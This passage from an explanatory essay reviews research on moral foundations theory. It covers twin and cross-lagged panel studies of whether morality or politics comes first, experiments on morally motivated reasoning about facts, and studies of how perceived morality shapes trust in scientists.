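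They also measured moral judgement with dilemmas of the kind used in research on fast and slow thinking, and found consistent evidence of heritability. So the weak results for the MFQ may reflect a problem with the questionnaire more than a fact about morality.

Zakharin and Bates (2022) got much higher estimates from two twin studies with 2,020 people in total. They estimated the heritability of what related foundations have in common, which filters out much of the noise in any single score, and got 49% for the individualizing foundations and 66% for the binding ones. They found less consistent evidence of separate genetic influences on each foundation, and suggest that the difference between authority and loyalty, for example, may be purely learned. They caution that both studies used shortened questionnaires, which may have been too crude to detect these separate influences.

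The broad clusters of moral concern are therefore probably heritable to some degree. This doesn't settle which comes first, because Haidt and his critics agree that political views are partly heritable too. Genes could affect politics through moral concerns, affect moral concerns through politics, or affect both separately. Inherited dispositions may also explain people's initial political views better than later changes in them, since there is some evidence that those changes have other causes. The twin study *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) attributes changes in social ideology to the environment that twins share, and changes in economic ideology to both shared and individual experiences.

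### How a cross-lagged study works

*Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* compared statistical models in which moral foundations shape support for authoritarianism and group hierarchy with models in which the influence runs the other way. The models with foundations first fitted better, but a single survey can't show which came first, so the researchers wanted experiments or longitudinal studies to confirm the direction.

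In a *cross-lagged panel study*, researchers measure both things in the same people at least twice. They can then check whether moral scores in 2008 help to predict politics in 2010 among people whose politics were the same in 2008, and whether politics in 2008 helps to predict moral scores in 2010 among people whose moral scores were the same in 2008. In its simplest form the analysis fits two equations:

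later politics = *a* × earlier politics + *b* × earlier moral score

later moral score = *c* × earlier moral score + *d* × earlier politics

The numbers *a* and *c* describe how stable moral foundations and political views are, and *b* and *d* are the cross-lagged effects. If *b* is clearly larger, moral foundations seem to come first, and if *d* is larger, political views do.

Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, used panel data to test whether moral foundations predict later ideology or ideology predicts later foundations. According to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*, their samples were more than a thousand participants in the American National Election Studies, more than 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Moral foundations did not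 predict later ideology, while ideology was two or three times better at predicting later foundations. People's political attitudes were also more stable than their moral scores.

"Two or three times better" compares the two effects, and both could be small. In their own summary, Hatemi and colleagues more cautiously report "some evidence" that political attitudes are the better predictor and conclude that political beliefs "might" drive moral evaluations. Hatemi also pointed out that one measure predicting another doesn't prove causation.

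#### What noise does to the result

Unreliable questionnaires do more than weaken the results of a cross-lagged study. They can make the wrong thing seem to come first.

Suppose that people's morals and politics never change and neither influences the other, but the two have a true correlation of .5. Researchers measure politics perfectly, but half of the variation in their moral scores is noise. Earlier politics then predicts later politics completely, and earlier moral scores add nothing, so *b* is zero. But the noise makes earlier moral scores a poor guide to people's real morals, so knowing their politics, which is correlated with their morals, improves the prediction of later moral scores. The analysis would estimate *d* at about .20, and politics would appear to shape morality even though it does not.

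The MFQ is noisier than a good measure of ideology, and this noise pushes the results in the direction that Hatemi and colleagues found. They designed the 2019 study partly to deal with this problem, and they report no support for the argument that measurement problems explain their earlier results. Their use of three samples also makes it less likely that the finding is an accident of one questionnaire. Still, it would be much more convincing if moral foundations had been measured as reliably as ideology.

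#### Lasting differences and real changes

The standard cross-lagged model also mixes lasting differences between people with changes within a person. Carol may always be more conservative, and more attached to tradition, than her neighbour Diane. Some of that lasting difference can appear in the model's results as an effect of attachment to tradition on conservatism, or the reverse.

Some researchers now use a *random-intercept* version, which gives each person their own baseline. Albath et al. (2024) used it in a study of psychological needs and belief in conspiracy theories, to separate people's stable dispositions from temporary departures from them. Researchers studying moral foundations could use it to test whether Carol's politics move further right than usual after she becomes more attached to tradition than usual, or whether her politics shift first. The model generally needs at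 least three rounds of measurement, so the two surveys of the Australian twins aren't enough.

The choice of model can matter a great deal. Danny Osborne and his colleagues used both versions to study openness to experience, a personality trait on which liberals tend to score higher than conservatives. PsyPost's *Openness does not predict within-person changes in political beliefs* reports that more than 17,000 people completed at least three rounds. When the researchers separated out people's lasting differences, changes in openness did not predict later changes in conservatism, or the reverse. This gives little support to the idea that personality comes before politics within individual adults.

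Both kinds of model are also limited because most panels start with adults. If a girl acquires a strong sense of loyalty at eight and starts supporting a party at eighteen, a panel that begins when she is forty will miss the years when both developed. It can show what tends to change first in later life, but not what originally formed her views.

### Voters during the 2016 election

An election campaign is a good time to look for changes in both directions, because people hear a lot about candidates' values in a few months. In *Moral Leadership in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Kidd and Vitriol (2021) surveyed 390 supporters of Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump online four times between July and November 2016. Participants described their own moral concerns using the MFQ and rated those of the candidates.

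Kidd and Vitriol expected voters mostly to adjust their own morals to match those of their favoured candidate. Republicans did move their moral beliefs towards those they saw in Trump, but they also moved their view of Trump towards their own beliefs. Democrats changed only their view of Clinton, whose morals they came to see as closer to their own. Influence therefore ran both ways among Republicans, and for Democrats the evidence favoured moral beliefs coming first, at least over one autumn.

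The study also gives a better idea of how stable foundation scores are. Between July and October, binding scores correlated at .56 and individualizing scores at .46, which is low for a supposedly lasting disposition. The scales had internal consistencies of about .8, and correcting for that much measurement error raises the correlations only to roughly .70 and .56. So Haidt's objection to the twin study can't account for all the instability. People's scores do seem to change, in this case during an unusually heated campaign.

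The sample was small and had an average age of 57. Only 41% of the people assigned to the study stayed to the end, though they differed little from those who left. The pattern could look different among younger voters or in an ordinary year.

### Changing the political context

In an experiment published in 2018, David Ciuk tested more directly whether politics shifts people's moral answers. Participants saw partisan or ideological cues before answering questions about moral foundations. According to Kidd and Vitriol's summary, the cues could change how strongly people endorsed specific foundations, and cues about the opposing group had a larger effect than cues about their own.

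Ciuk's experiment is good evidence that political context can affect foundation scores, because the experimenter controlled the context. It is weaker evidence that politics forms people's moral concerns, because it can't show whether the effect lasts. Someone who has just been reminded that she is a Democrat may answer a question about patriotism as she thinks a Democrat would, and that influence may soon fade.

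The same thing happens with personality. *Reconsidering the link between self-reported personality traits and political preferences* found that people who saw a subtle political prompt at the start of a survey described their personalities in ways that better matched the political preferences they had stated earlier. The researchers warn that measuring personality within a political survey may exaggerate personality's influence on politics. A study that asks about a party, then about moral foundations, and then about trust in the CDC would run the same risk.

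Events outside politics could also shift moral scores. In two nationally representative samples, people in Britain questioned shortly after the London bombings of July 2005 endorsed loyalty more and fairness less than other people had shortly before. But Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement*, questioned the same 237 Americans before and after the pandemic began and found no systematic change in any foundation, even among those who felt most threatened. An enemy attack may affect moral scores in a way that a virus doesn't, or the British result may partly reflect differences between the two samples. Vartanova and colleagues looked for a general shift, so individuals could still have moved in opposite directions.

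### Motives behind both

Perhaps neither morality nor politics comes first, because both grow out of psychological needs. John Jost and his colleagues have long argued that people with a strong need to reduce uncertainty and threat find conservative ideas appealing. *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* (Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues, 2020), which Jost co-authored, applied this argument to moral foundations in two studies.

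In the first study, 225 students at New York University filled in questionnaires about their motives, morals and politics. The binding foundations correlated with a need for closure, meaning a wish for definite answers (.35), and with anxiety about death (.28), but barely with empathy (.07). The individualizing foundations correlated with empathy (.38), and their correlations with the need for closure and death anxiety were close to zero.

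Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues consider their results consistent with Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith's view that politics produces moral foundations. That seems too generous to this view, because a need for certainty could make someone both conservative and respectful of authority without either trait causing the other. The correlations also fit Haidt's view, since someone with strong innate concerns about order might come to dislike uncertainty. Correlations from one questionnaire session can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do make it doubtful that moral foundations are the most basic part of a person's moral psychology.

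Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues also argue that concerns about loyalty, authority and purity may not be genuinely moral. This is a question about which concerns to call moral, and the extended theory doesn't depend on the answer. A person's wish for order can lead them to trust a police chief whether or not that wish counts as moral.

Graham also thinks that culture and temperament probably influence both moral judgements and ideology. In Deseret News' *The chicken-egg question underneath America's political divide*, he calls his answer to which comes first honest but "unsatisfying", though it is probably the best answer for now. The cross-lagged evidence leans towards politics coming first in adults, but measurement error could explain part of that result, and the election panel found influence in both directions.

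Researchers are still studying this question. *Which Comes First*, presented at a conference in April 2026, describes a panel study during the 2024 US presidential election that compared ideology and partisanship with four frameworks for measuring values. Its abstract describes the design but gives no results. Using several frameworks should help show whether earlier findings were specific to the MFQ. The MFQ-2 would suit future panels because its more reliable scores would reduce the bias towards finding that political views come first.

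### What studies of trust would have to show

Moral concerns that Carol learned from her party could still affect whom she trusts, just as concerns learned from parents or schools could. But for Schwabe's claims to hold, the concerns must affect trust among people with the same politics.

Studies of trust therefore need to measure party and ideology as well as moral foundations, preferably before the dispute begins. For example, people with higher purity scores in 2019 might be more likely to distrust vaccine experts in 2021 than others who voted the same way in 2016. Party loyalty alone would then be a poor explanation of their distrust. If the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for voting, a high purity score might indicate little more than which politicians a person listens to.

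## How moral judgement changes what people believe about facts

Schwabe's second claim, that moral intuitions influence beliefs about facts, doesn't depend on where the intuitions came from. A woman who learned from her party that the death penalty is wrong could end up with the same distorted view of its effects as someone who has always recoiled from killing.

In May 2015, Nebraska legislators overrode their governor's veto and abolished the death penalty. Supporters of the ban argued that executions were immoral and failed to deter crime. The governor, Pete Ricketts, thought executions were consistent with Catholic teaching and good for public safety. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto use this dispute in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* to illustrate *moral coherence*, the tendency to bring beliefs about what an act achieves into line with feelings about whether it is right.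 Neither side saw a trade-off, although the moral policy may not be the one that works.

### Acts that seem wrong also seem useless

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked 1,567 visitors to YourMorals.org about capital punishment, the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research and teaching teenagers about condoms. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, participants rated how wrong each practice was and said whether it would be wrong even if it achieved its aims. They then estimated its costs and benefits. The more strongly people believed that condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease, the less they thought condoms worked, and the more they thought the lessons encouraged teenagers to have sex. The same pattern held for the other three issues.

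Moral judgements and factual beliefs were also linked in the hypothetical case of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. People who thought it wrong to push him also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would suffer more.

These correlations may arise because people's factual beliefs shape their moral judgements. Someone who believes that executions deter nobody and sometimes kill the wrong person has good reason to think them wrong. Liu and Ditto tried to rule out this explanation by asking people to suppose that the practice worked, but that is hard to do on request, and some participants may have repeated their overall opinion.

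Liu and Ditto also ran an experiment. They measured participants' moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment before and after they read one of two essays. One essay defended capital punishment as inherently moral, the other attacked it as inherently immoral, and neither mentioned costs or benefits. People who read the attack came to see capital punishment as more immoral. They also became more inclined to think it killed innocent people and less inclined to think it prevented crime. People who read the defence moved the other way on both the morality and the facts.

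This is the best evidence for Schwabe's second claim, because participants were randomly assigned essays to read and the essays contained no information about effects. However, participants answered the same questions before and after reading, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. An essay on the wrongness of executions may also have reminded readers of a wrongful conviction they had heard about, in which case they changed their minds because of evidence they already had. Liu and colleagues call for more experiments that cover more issues and use other ways to change people's moral intuitions.

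Factual beliefs also influence moral judgements. Liu and colleagues review research in which people judged the same act differently depending on how serious its consequences turned out to be. Moral coherence allows for influence in both directions, so researchers can't tell from a correlation between moral and factual beliefs how much of it comes from moral judgements distorting factual beliefs.

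Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how group values affect people's beliefs about risk, discussed Liu and Ditto's results for the Cultural Cognition Project. He thinks they count against Haidt's contrast between liberals who care about harm and conservatives who care about purity, because conservatives also defended their positions by pointing to consequences. Moral and factual beliefs were somewhat more closely aligned among conservatives. But people's judgements may not start from the reasons they give. A father could object to condom lessons because they offend his sense of purity and only later come to believe that they do harm, as Schwabe's claim would predict.

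In *What Is Right Is Right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto describe a longer process in which an issue first takes on moral significance, people then construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral view, and their social surroundings reinforce the result. An experiment in which people read an essay alone can test only the second step.

### Harm done on purpose

If moral judgement distorts factual beliefs, people should also misjudge the size of a harm when they blame someone for it. Ames and Fiske (2013) tested this in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They’re Not* by describing identical harms and varying only whether someone had intended them. In one study, 80 people read about a chief executive whose decision cost his employees money. They thought the loss was more harmful if he had caused it deliberately.

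Moyer's Scientific American article *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes another study, in which participants estimated the damage caused by a diversion of water. The actual damage was $2,862. Participants who believed the diversion was accidental guessed $2,753 on average, while those who believed it was deliberate guessed $5,120, which was 79% too high. Since the sum had a correct answer, it is difficult to call the higher figure a reasonable difference of opinion.

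People still exaggerated intended harms when Ames and Fiske rewarded them for accuracy. In a statistical analysis, the wish to blame someone accounted for the whole effect, although this kind of analysis can't prove that the wish caused the exaggeration. Memory can shift in the same way. In a 2006 study by David Pizarro and colleagues, people remembered a diner's unpaid bill as larger if they had read that he deliberately left without paying.

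Ames and Fiske suggest, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, that governments may spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism compared with malnutrition or global warming. But their result comes from a dispute over water, which is very different from government spending, and intent can be a good reason to spend more, because a terrorist who fails may try again. The result may also apply to vaccines. A parent who thinks a drug company deliberately hid a side effect might, for that reason alone, come to believe the side effect is worse than it is.

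### Beliefs that people think they ought to hold

Ames and Fiske's participants presumably thought they were just estimating a sum. Psychologists have long assumed that people don't notice their own *motivated reasoning*, in which the conclusion a person wants affects how they weigh the evidence. On this view, people want to be objective, so they would correct any bias they noticed.

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, asked whether people approve of letting morality influence factual beliefs. In the first of three studies, 839 American adults each read one of six stories in which the evidence supported one belief and a moral consideration favoured another. In one story, Adam hears that the police have found cocaine in the room of his childhood friend John. John has no room-mate and has been seen with drug dealers, but he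 asks Adam to believe him.

Participants first imagined that an advanced AI had scanned Adam's mind, and they estimated how likely this detached observer would consider John's innocence to be. Then they reported how likely Adam *ought* to consider it. The table gives the average answers.

| Hopeful belief | Best estimate from the evidence | What the person ought to believe |
|---|---|---|
| A newlywed's marriage will last | 49% | 68% |
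| A woman's husband will survive a rare cancer | 24% | 36% |
| A badly behaved new pupil will behave tomorrow | 17% | 25% |
| An approaching Black man is not dangerous, despite local crime statistics | 30% | 39% |
| A friend is innocent of possessing cocaine | 39% | 44% |
| An approaching woman is a surgeon, not a nurse | 30% | 31% |

In every story but the last, participants on average thought the person should be more hopeful than the evidence warranted. The answers about John are especially informative because Adam's beliefs can't change whose cocaine it was, whereas a husband's optimism might help his marriage last.

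There are two ways to justify a belief like Adam's. He could demand more proof before believing something bad about a friend than before believing something good. Or he could admit that the evidence is against John but decide he owes John his trust anyway. Participants accepted both. They thought the same evidence allowed the person in the story to be slightly more optimistic than the AI (54% against 50%), but no more pessimistic. And 17% recommended a more optimistic belief than they thought the evidence allowed.

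The participants lowered their standard of proof only for the morally attractive conclusion. Demanding more proof can be sensible when a mistake would do serious harm. A parent who may have left a child in a hot car should check again, even if she is fairly sure she didn't. But that kind of caution would make people slower to accept any conclusion, so it doesn't explain the difference.

The other two studies compared people with the same evidence but different obligations. In the third, a newlywed named Brian reads that 70% of couples like him and his wife divorce within five years, and he tells his friend Patrick everything he knows about the marriage. Cusimano and Lombrozo kept only the 142 of 233 participants who thought the two men had practically the same evidence. On average, these participants took that evidence to imply a nearly 60% chance of divorce. They still rated Brian as more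 justified in believing there was no chance of divorce (5.2 out of 7) than in believing there was a 70% chance (4.1). They even thought he had better evidence for the first belief. For Patrick, they rated the two beliefs about equally.

Participants in these studies judged what characters in a story should believe. Cusimano told PsyPost that the studies don't show that people actually reason this way, only that they think it would be right to. Participants also thought evidence mattered a lot. On average, they wanted the characters to give the hopeful outcome a 41% chance, which is above the 31% they thought accurate but still below 50%.

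### Knowing about one's own bias

In a later paper, *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) studied people's own beliefs. In the first two studies, 347 adults considered propositions such as "God exists", "genetically modified foods are safe" and "black holes exist". They rated their evidence for each one and how much believing it would make them a better or more helpful person.

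Participants believed 90% of the propositions that they thought their evidence favoured and 17% of the others. But among the fifth of beliefs with the highest moral value, they believed 43% of the propositions that their evidence didn't favour, and mostly felt justified in doing so. Examples included the beliefs that people have free will and that animals suffer in the same way as humans. The propositions that the evidence didn't favour include those where it seemed evenly balanced, so some participants were using moral considerations to decide a balanced case rather than believing against the evidence.

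People who knowingly hold a belief for moral reasons respond to correction differently from people with an unconscious bias. Someone who wants to be objective should try to correct a bias when a friend points it out. But Adam already knows that loyalty affects his opinion of John, and he may be proud of it.

Schwabe's theory, much like Haidt's social intuitionist model, describes rapid intuitions that act before explicit reasoning. When Adam decides to give John the benefit of the doubt, though, he is using a moral consideration as a step in his explicit reasoning. Cusimano and Lombrozo's results therefore support the idea that morality affects factual beliefs, but they don't show that it does so through rapid intuitions.

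Jettinghoff's doctoral thesis, *Believe What You Will* (2025), found that many people approve of letting moral goals guide their beliefs about facts. Those who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias, while those who disapproved did not. But even people who said that only accuracy should count became biased when Jettinghoff gave them a moral motive, so their principles didn't fully protect them from bias.

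### Different starting beliefs

Much of the research on motivated reasoning concerns politics, and a lot of it copies a 1979 Stanford experiment. The researchers showed people a study of whether capital punishment deters crime, varying only its conclusion, and asked whether the study was good. People tended to think better of the study when they liked its conclusion. Ditto told the University of California's news service that liberals and conservatives both do this.

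Ditto and his colleagues combined 51 such experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, in a 2019 meta-analysis. They defined partisan bias as judging otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports one's own political side. The average effect was a correlation of about .25, nearly the same for liberals and conservatives.

The pattern is well established, but it may not be bias. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that executions deter murder, and Tom thinks there is a 90% chance. Both expect 80% of studies on the subject to be sound and therefore to get the right answer. They expect the other 20% to be flawed, and equally likely to report either result. Then a study reports that executions do deter murder. By the rules of probability, the chance that this study is sound is now

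(0.8 × prior belief) ÷ (0.8 × prior belief + 0.2 × 0.5)

where "prior belief" is how likely the person thought deterrence was beforehand. For Ruth this gives 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 44%, and for Tom it gives 0.72 ÷ 0.82, or 88%. Tom thinks much better of the study than Ruth does, though neither of them has indulged in any wishful thinking. They also both learned from it. Ruth now thinks the chance of deterrence is 50%, and Tom thinks it is 99%.

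People often, and reasonably, doubt a source that contradicts what they already have good reason to believe. If a bathroom scale showed that you had lost twenty kilos overnight, you would doubt the scale.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this problem undermines many of the standard experiments. To show that a motive affects reasoning, researchers have to change the motive without changing anything else that affects reasoning. Switching a study's conclusion changes how welcome it is to each reader, but also how plausible it seems. Switching which party endorses a claim has a similar problem, because people may treat the endorsement as evidence of how reliable the claim is.

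The same doubt applies to other findings. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, a 2023 registered report, found that people more readily believed statements that suited their politics, whether or not the statements were true. Ruth and Tom would show the same pattern. One of Cusimano and Lombrozo's later studies compared reactions to two real studies of restaurant tipping, only one of which found that ethnic minorities tipped less. Readers who already doubted this difference would have reason to judge that study more harshly, although participants also reported that moral considerations had influenced them.

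Most of this criticism doesn't apply to Liu and Ditto's essay experiment, because the essays gave readers no factual findings to assess. Most of it also doesn't apply to Ames and Fiske's experiment, because the sum they asked participants to work out had a right answer.

The objection also doesn't settle where Ruth's 10% came from. She may have arrived at it by reading criminology, or she may have disliked executions since childhood and gradually absorbed the facts that suited her. In the second case, moral judgement did shape her factual beliefs, but years before the experiment. *Reasoning about climate change*, a 2023 paper, points out that political identity can influence prior beliefs. If an effect disappears once researchers account for prior beliefs, it is no longer evidence for motivated reasoning, but motives may still have shaped those beliefs.

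### Telling the two apart

To separate motives from prior beliefs, an experiment has to measure what people believe first, then give them news that is equally surprising to everyone. The economist Michael Thaler published a way of doing this in 2024. He asked Americans factual questions on political topics and had them give a figure that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They were then told either that the answer was above their figure or that it was below, and had to judge whether this message came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied.

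Thaler found that people trust a message more when it favours their political party, even when their prior beliefs give them no reason to. Suppose a man estimates the figure for some crime at 50 and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below that. Whether he is told "above 50" or "below 50", neither message should change how much he trusts its source. His prior belief therefore can't explain why he trusts the message that favours his party more, provided that he gave his real estimate. The experiment shows that political motives affect how people judge information, but it doesn't isolate moral motives.

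Researchers can also change the moral value itself and then measure factual beliefs, as Liu and Ditto did. In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2022) studied the effect of moral values on factual beliefs in a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 1,500 Americans. Values influenced beliefs, which shouldn't happen if people respond only to evidence. Paying people to distort their beliefs had no such effect, so moral values seem to motivate people in a way that money does not. The effect of values depended on people's prior political leanings, so people may be adopting the facts that go with their side, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to moral concerns alone.

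### Which studies bear on moral foundations

The extended theory predicts that people with different foundation scores will come to believe different facts. The main studies in this area measured or varied something else:

| Source | What stood for morality or politics | Judgement about facts |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Ditto | How wrong an act seemed, and essays that changed this | Its costs and benefits |
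| Ames and Fiske | Whether someone intended a harm | The size of the harm |
| Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020 | A character's moral obligations | What the character should believe |
| Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023 | The moral value of holding a belief | Participants' own beliefs |
| Ditto's meta-analysis | Political side | The quality of identical information |

None of these is a foundation score. Neither is moral conviction, which measures how strongly a person moralises an issue but not whether purity or fairness is the reason. In a doctoral thesis, Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgements without making them more accurate. Political side is also a poor substitute for foundation scores, since the two are only loosely related.

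Cusimano and Lombrozo suggest that because conservatives attach more value to loyalty and authority, they may be more likely to demand that people believe the best of their friends or leaders. The two researchers left this question for future work.

A direct test could adapt the capital punishment experiment. Researchers would measure people's foundation scores and politics, then some weeks later ask them how risky they think a new vaccine is. Each participant would then read an essay that opposes the vaccine on grounds of either purity or fairness, without making claims about its effects, and estimate the risks again. If the theory is right, the purity essay should raise the estimates most among people with high purity scores, even when they are compared with people who share their politics. The researchers would need a purity scale that covers fear of contamination, which the MFQ-2 barely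 measures.

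## Which experts and institutions seem trustworthy

Schwabe's third claim is that moral intuitions also affect whom people trust, so that people with different moral concerns find different authorities plausible. If a parent overestimates a vaccine's risks because the injection feels wrong, a good doctor could correct the mistake, but only if the parent believes the doctor. If Schwabe is right, the people who most need correcting may be the most inclined to dismiss the experts who could correct them.

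Most people have no way of judging an expert's claim, so they have to judge the expert. A parent who reads that a new vaccine is safe can't rerun the trial, but she can ask who ran it, who paid for it and whether those people seem honest. *'Follow the science'* (Seyd, Hamm and colleagues, 2024) suggests that many people did this during the coronavirus pandemic, when few knew enough to assess the scientists' advice.

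Researchers often divide judgements of trustworthiness into three parts, following a model that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. *Ability* is whether the expert knows the subject, *benevolence* is whether she cares about the people she advises, and *integrity* is whether she keeps to acceptable principles, such as telling the truth. The last two are moral judgements. The extended theory requires that these two affect trust, and that people judge the same expert differently because their own moral concerns differ. There is plenty of evidence for the first requirement and much less for the second.

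### Attacking the scientist

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) had 439 American students read short scientific claims on unfamiliar subjects, each from a named researcher. In one, for example, a Dr Martinez had found that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims were followed by a sentence criticising either the research or the researcher. The students then rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each claim on a six-point scale. The team repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States.

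The table gives the average fall in support for a claim, in points on that scale.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The research had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
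| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues think the scientist is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four criticisms were about equally damaging, and the last two had no statistically significant effect. Learning that a company paid the scientist hurt a claim as much as learning that the study was badly designed. Barnes and colleagues had wrongly expected attacks on the data to do more harm than attacks on the person.

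The attacks on honesty were stronger than the attacks on ability, since an official finding of fraud is much worse than a rumour of sloppiness, so people may still care about ability. Seyd and colleagues described competence more plainly in a survey of 1,501 people in Britain and 1,499 in the United States. They showed some participants pairs of imaginary scientists advising the government on COVID-19 and asked which of the two they would trust more. The scientists differed in eight ways, including the quality of their work, whether they admitted past mistakes, and how far they were in touch with ordinary life. Competence mattered a lot, though people also cared about how the scientists behaved and how they related to the wider population.

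Parents are also likely to encounter attacks on motives. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites contain claims that conflicts of interest are widespread in medical research.

### Forty-five kinds of scientist

Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, asked 2,780 Americans to each rate four randomly chosen types of scientists on competence, assertiveness, morality and warmth. The morality ratings used pairs of words such as "unjust–just" and "unfair–fair". Participants then rated their trust in each type from 1 to 7.

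Trust was fairly high for nearly all types of scientist. Marine biologists scored highest at 5.54, closely followed by neuroscientists, while economists (4.28) and political scientists (3.71) scored lowest. Perceived morality was the best predictor of trust. For example, among participants who otherwise rated climatologists the same, those who rated them one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) more moral trusted them 0.44 standard deviations more. The figure was 0.19 for competence and below 0.1 for both warmth and assertiveness.

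A scientist's competence mattered about equally to trust across fields. Morality mattered most for scientists who work on contested subjects, such as climate science, politics and economics, and it mattered less for geographers than for pharmacologists. This makes sense if people question a scientist's motives when the findings have political consequences, which they seldom do in geography.

The link between moral judgments and trust could have other explanations, though. Someone who hates the idea of a carbon tax may dislike what climatologists say, and so rate them as both unfair and untrustworthy. Or distrusting climatologists may lead people to think less of their morals. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations, as Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge when they call for experiments.

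Some of the 0.44 also comes from the method, because participants answered one seven-point question after another about the same people, and someone in a generous mood will score everything higher. In a different task, participants imagined an urgent national problem and divided 100 points of influence among seven parties. Scientists received 25.5 points on average, compared with 18.1 for citizens and 7.5 for politicians. Perceived morality still predicted how many points scientists got, but the figure fell to 0.14, barely above the 0.10 for competence. The link between morality and points also no longer clearly varied between fields. The finding about contested subjects therefore concerns how much people say they trust scientists, and may not apply to how much influence they would give them.

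"Moral" in this study also means just and fair. People may think a virologist is perfectly fair and still feel that she doesn't respect tradition or the purity of the body.

### What people think scientists care about

*The Immoral Landscape* (Rutjens and Heine, 2016) reports ten studies with 2,328 Americans. In the first seven, participants read about a man who had done something terrible, then chose which was more probable, that he was a sports fan or that he was both a sports fan and a scientist. The second can't be more probable, because every sports fan who is a scientist is also a sports fan. People tend to pick it anyway if "scientist" seems to fit the story.

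When the man had murdered five homeless people, 35% picked the impossible answer for scientists, against 17% for comparison groups such as teachers and lawyers. For consensual incest, the figures were 25% and 6%. But they were 3% and 5% for cheating at cards, and 6% and 10% for mocking an obese woman and kicking a dog, and neither difference was statistically significant. Rutjens and Heine classify murder and incest mainly as violations of purity, and cheating and cruelty as violations of fairness and care. Purity is a strange category for serial murder. Another possible explanation is that people associate scientists with the cold, bizarre behaviour they show in films, and that the moral foundations have little to do with the results.

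In the eighth study, which tested the foundations directly, about a hundred American adults answered half of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as they thought a man named John would. Some read that John was a scientist, and the others read that he was a sports fan. The effect sizes below are roughly the share of the variation in answers that John's description accounts for, and by convention anything above .14 is large.

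| Foundation | How the scientist compared with the sports fan | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Care | No significant difference | – |
| Fairness | No significant difference | – |
| Loyalty | Cares less | .47 |
| Authority | Cares less | .24 |
| Purity | Cares less | .09 |

So participants thought that a scientist has ordinary feelings about cruelty and injustice but less concern for the things that hold groups together.

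The loyalty result is very large, but the comparison with sports fans probably explains a good part of it. Sports teams are a standard example of a modern trigger of the loyalty foundation, and one of the questions was whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. A group with no special tie to loyalty, such as accountants, would have been a more informative comparison. The purity result is less open to this objection, because sports fans are not seen as especially pure, but it is also the smallest of the three.

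These results suggest a way for moral concerns to affect trust. People who care a lot about loyalty and tradition may feel that scientists lack something important, whereas people who value only care and fairness would not. But Rutjens and Heine didn't ask whether anyone trusted John. They also found that adjusting for participants' own foundation scores and politics didn't change the results, so the stereotype doesn't seem limited to people with particular moral or political views. We can only guess whether it puts some people off more than others.

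#### Which scientist, and which morality?

Surveys find that people admire scientists, but other studies find that people suspect them of incest, and these results are hard to reconcile. *The (im-)moral scientist* (Rutjens, Niehoff and Heine, 2022) suggests that the contradiction might come from how researchers measure morality and which scientists people have in mind.

In the first of two studies, 140 students in Amsterdam rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how moral several characters were, with "moral" meaning honest, sincere and trustworthy. The typical scientist scored 5.10, higher than an atheist (4.76) and not significantly different from a religious person (4.87). Participants in the earlier research had rated scientists lower on loyalty, authority and purity, which are separate from honesty.

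The students also rated either a scientist at a university or one in the pharmaceutical industry:

| Rating | University scientist | Industry scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 6.20 | 5.93 |
| Morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy) | 5.74 | 4.12 |
| Concern for care and honesty | 5.20 | 4.06 |
| Concern for loyalty, authority and purity | 4.20 | 4.02 |

The students rated the two scientists almost equally competent but more than a point and a half apart on morality. The scientists barely differed on the binding concerns taken together, although the university scientist scored a little higher on loyalty and purity and the industry scientist a little higher on authority. So a parent who thinks drug companies bought the researchers can distrust them without being unusually concerned about purity, because researchers who put profit before patients would bother nearly anybody.

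The sample was small, young, 77% female and based in the Netherlands, and the researchers used a question about naturalness as a stand-in for purity. Still, people's views of scientists' morality clearly depend on the kind of scientist, so studies that ask about "scientists" in general average over groups that the public sees very differently.

### Sharing a person's values

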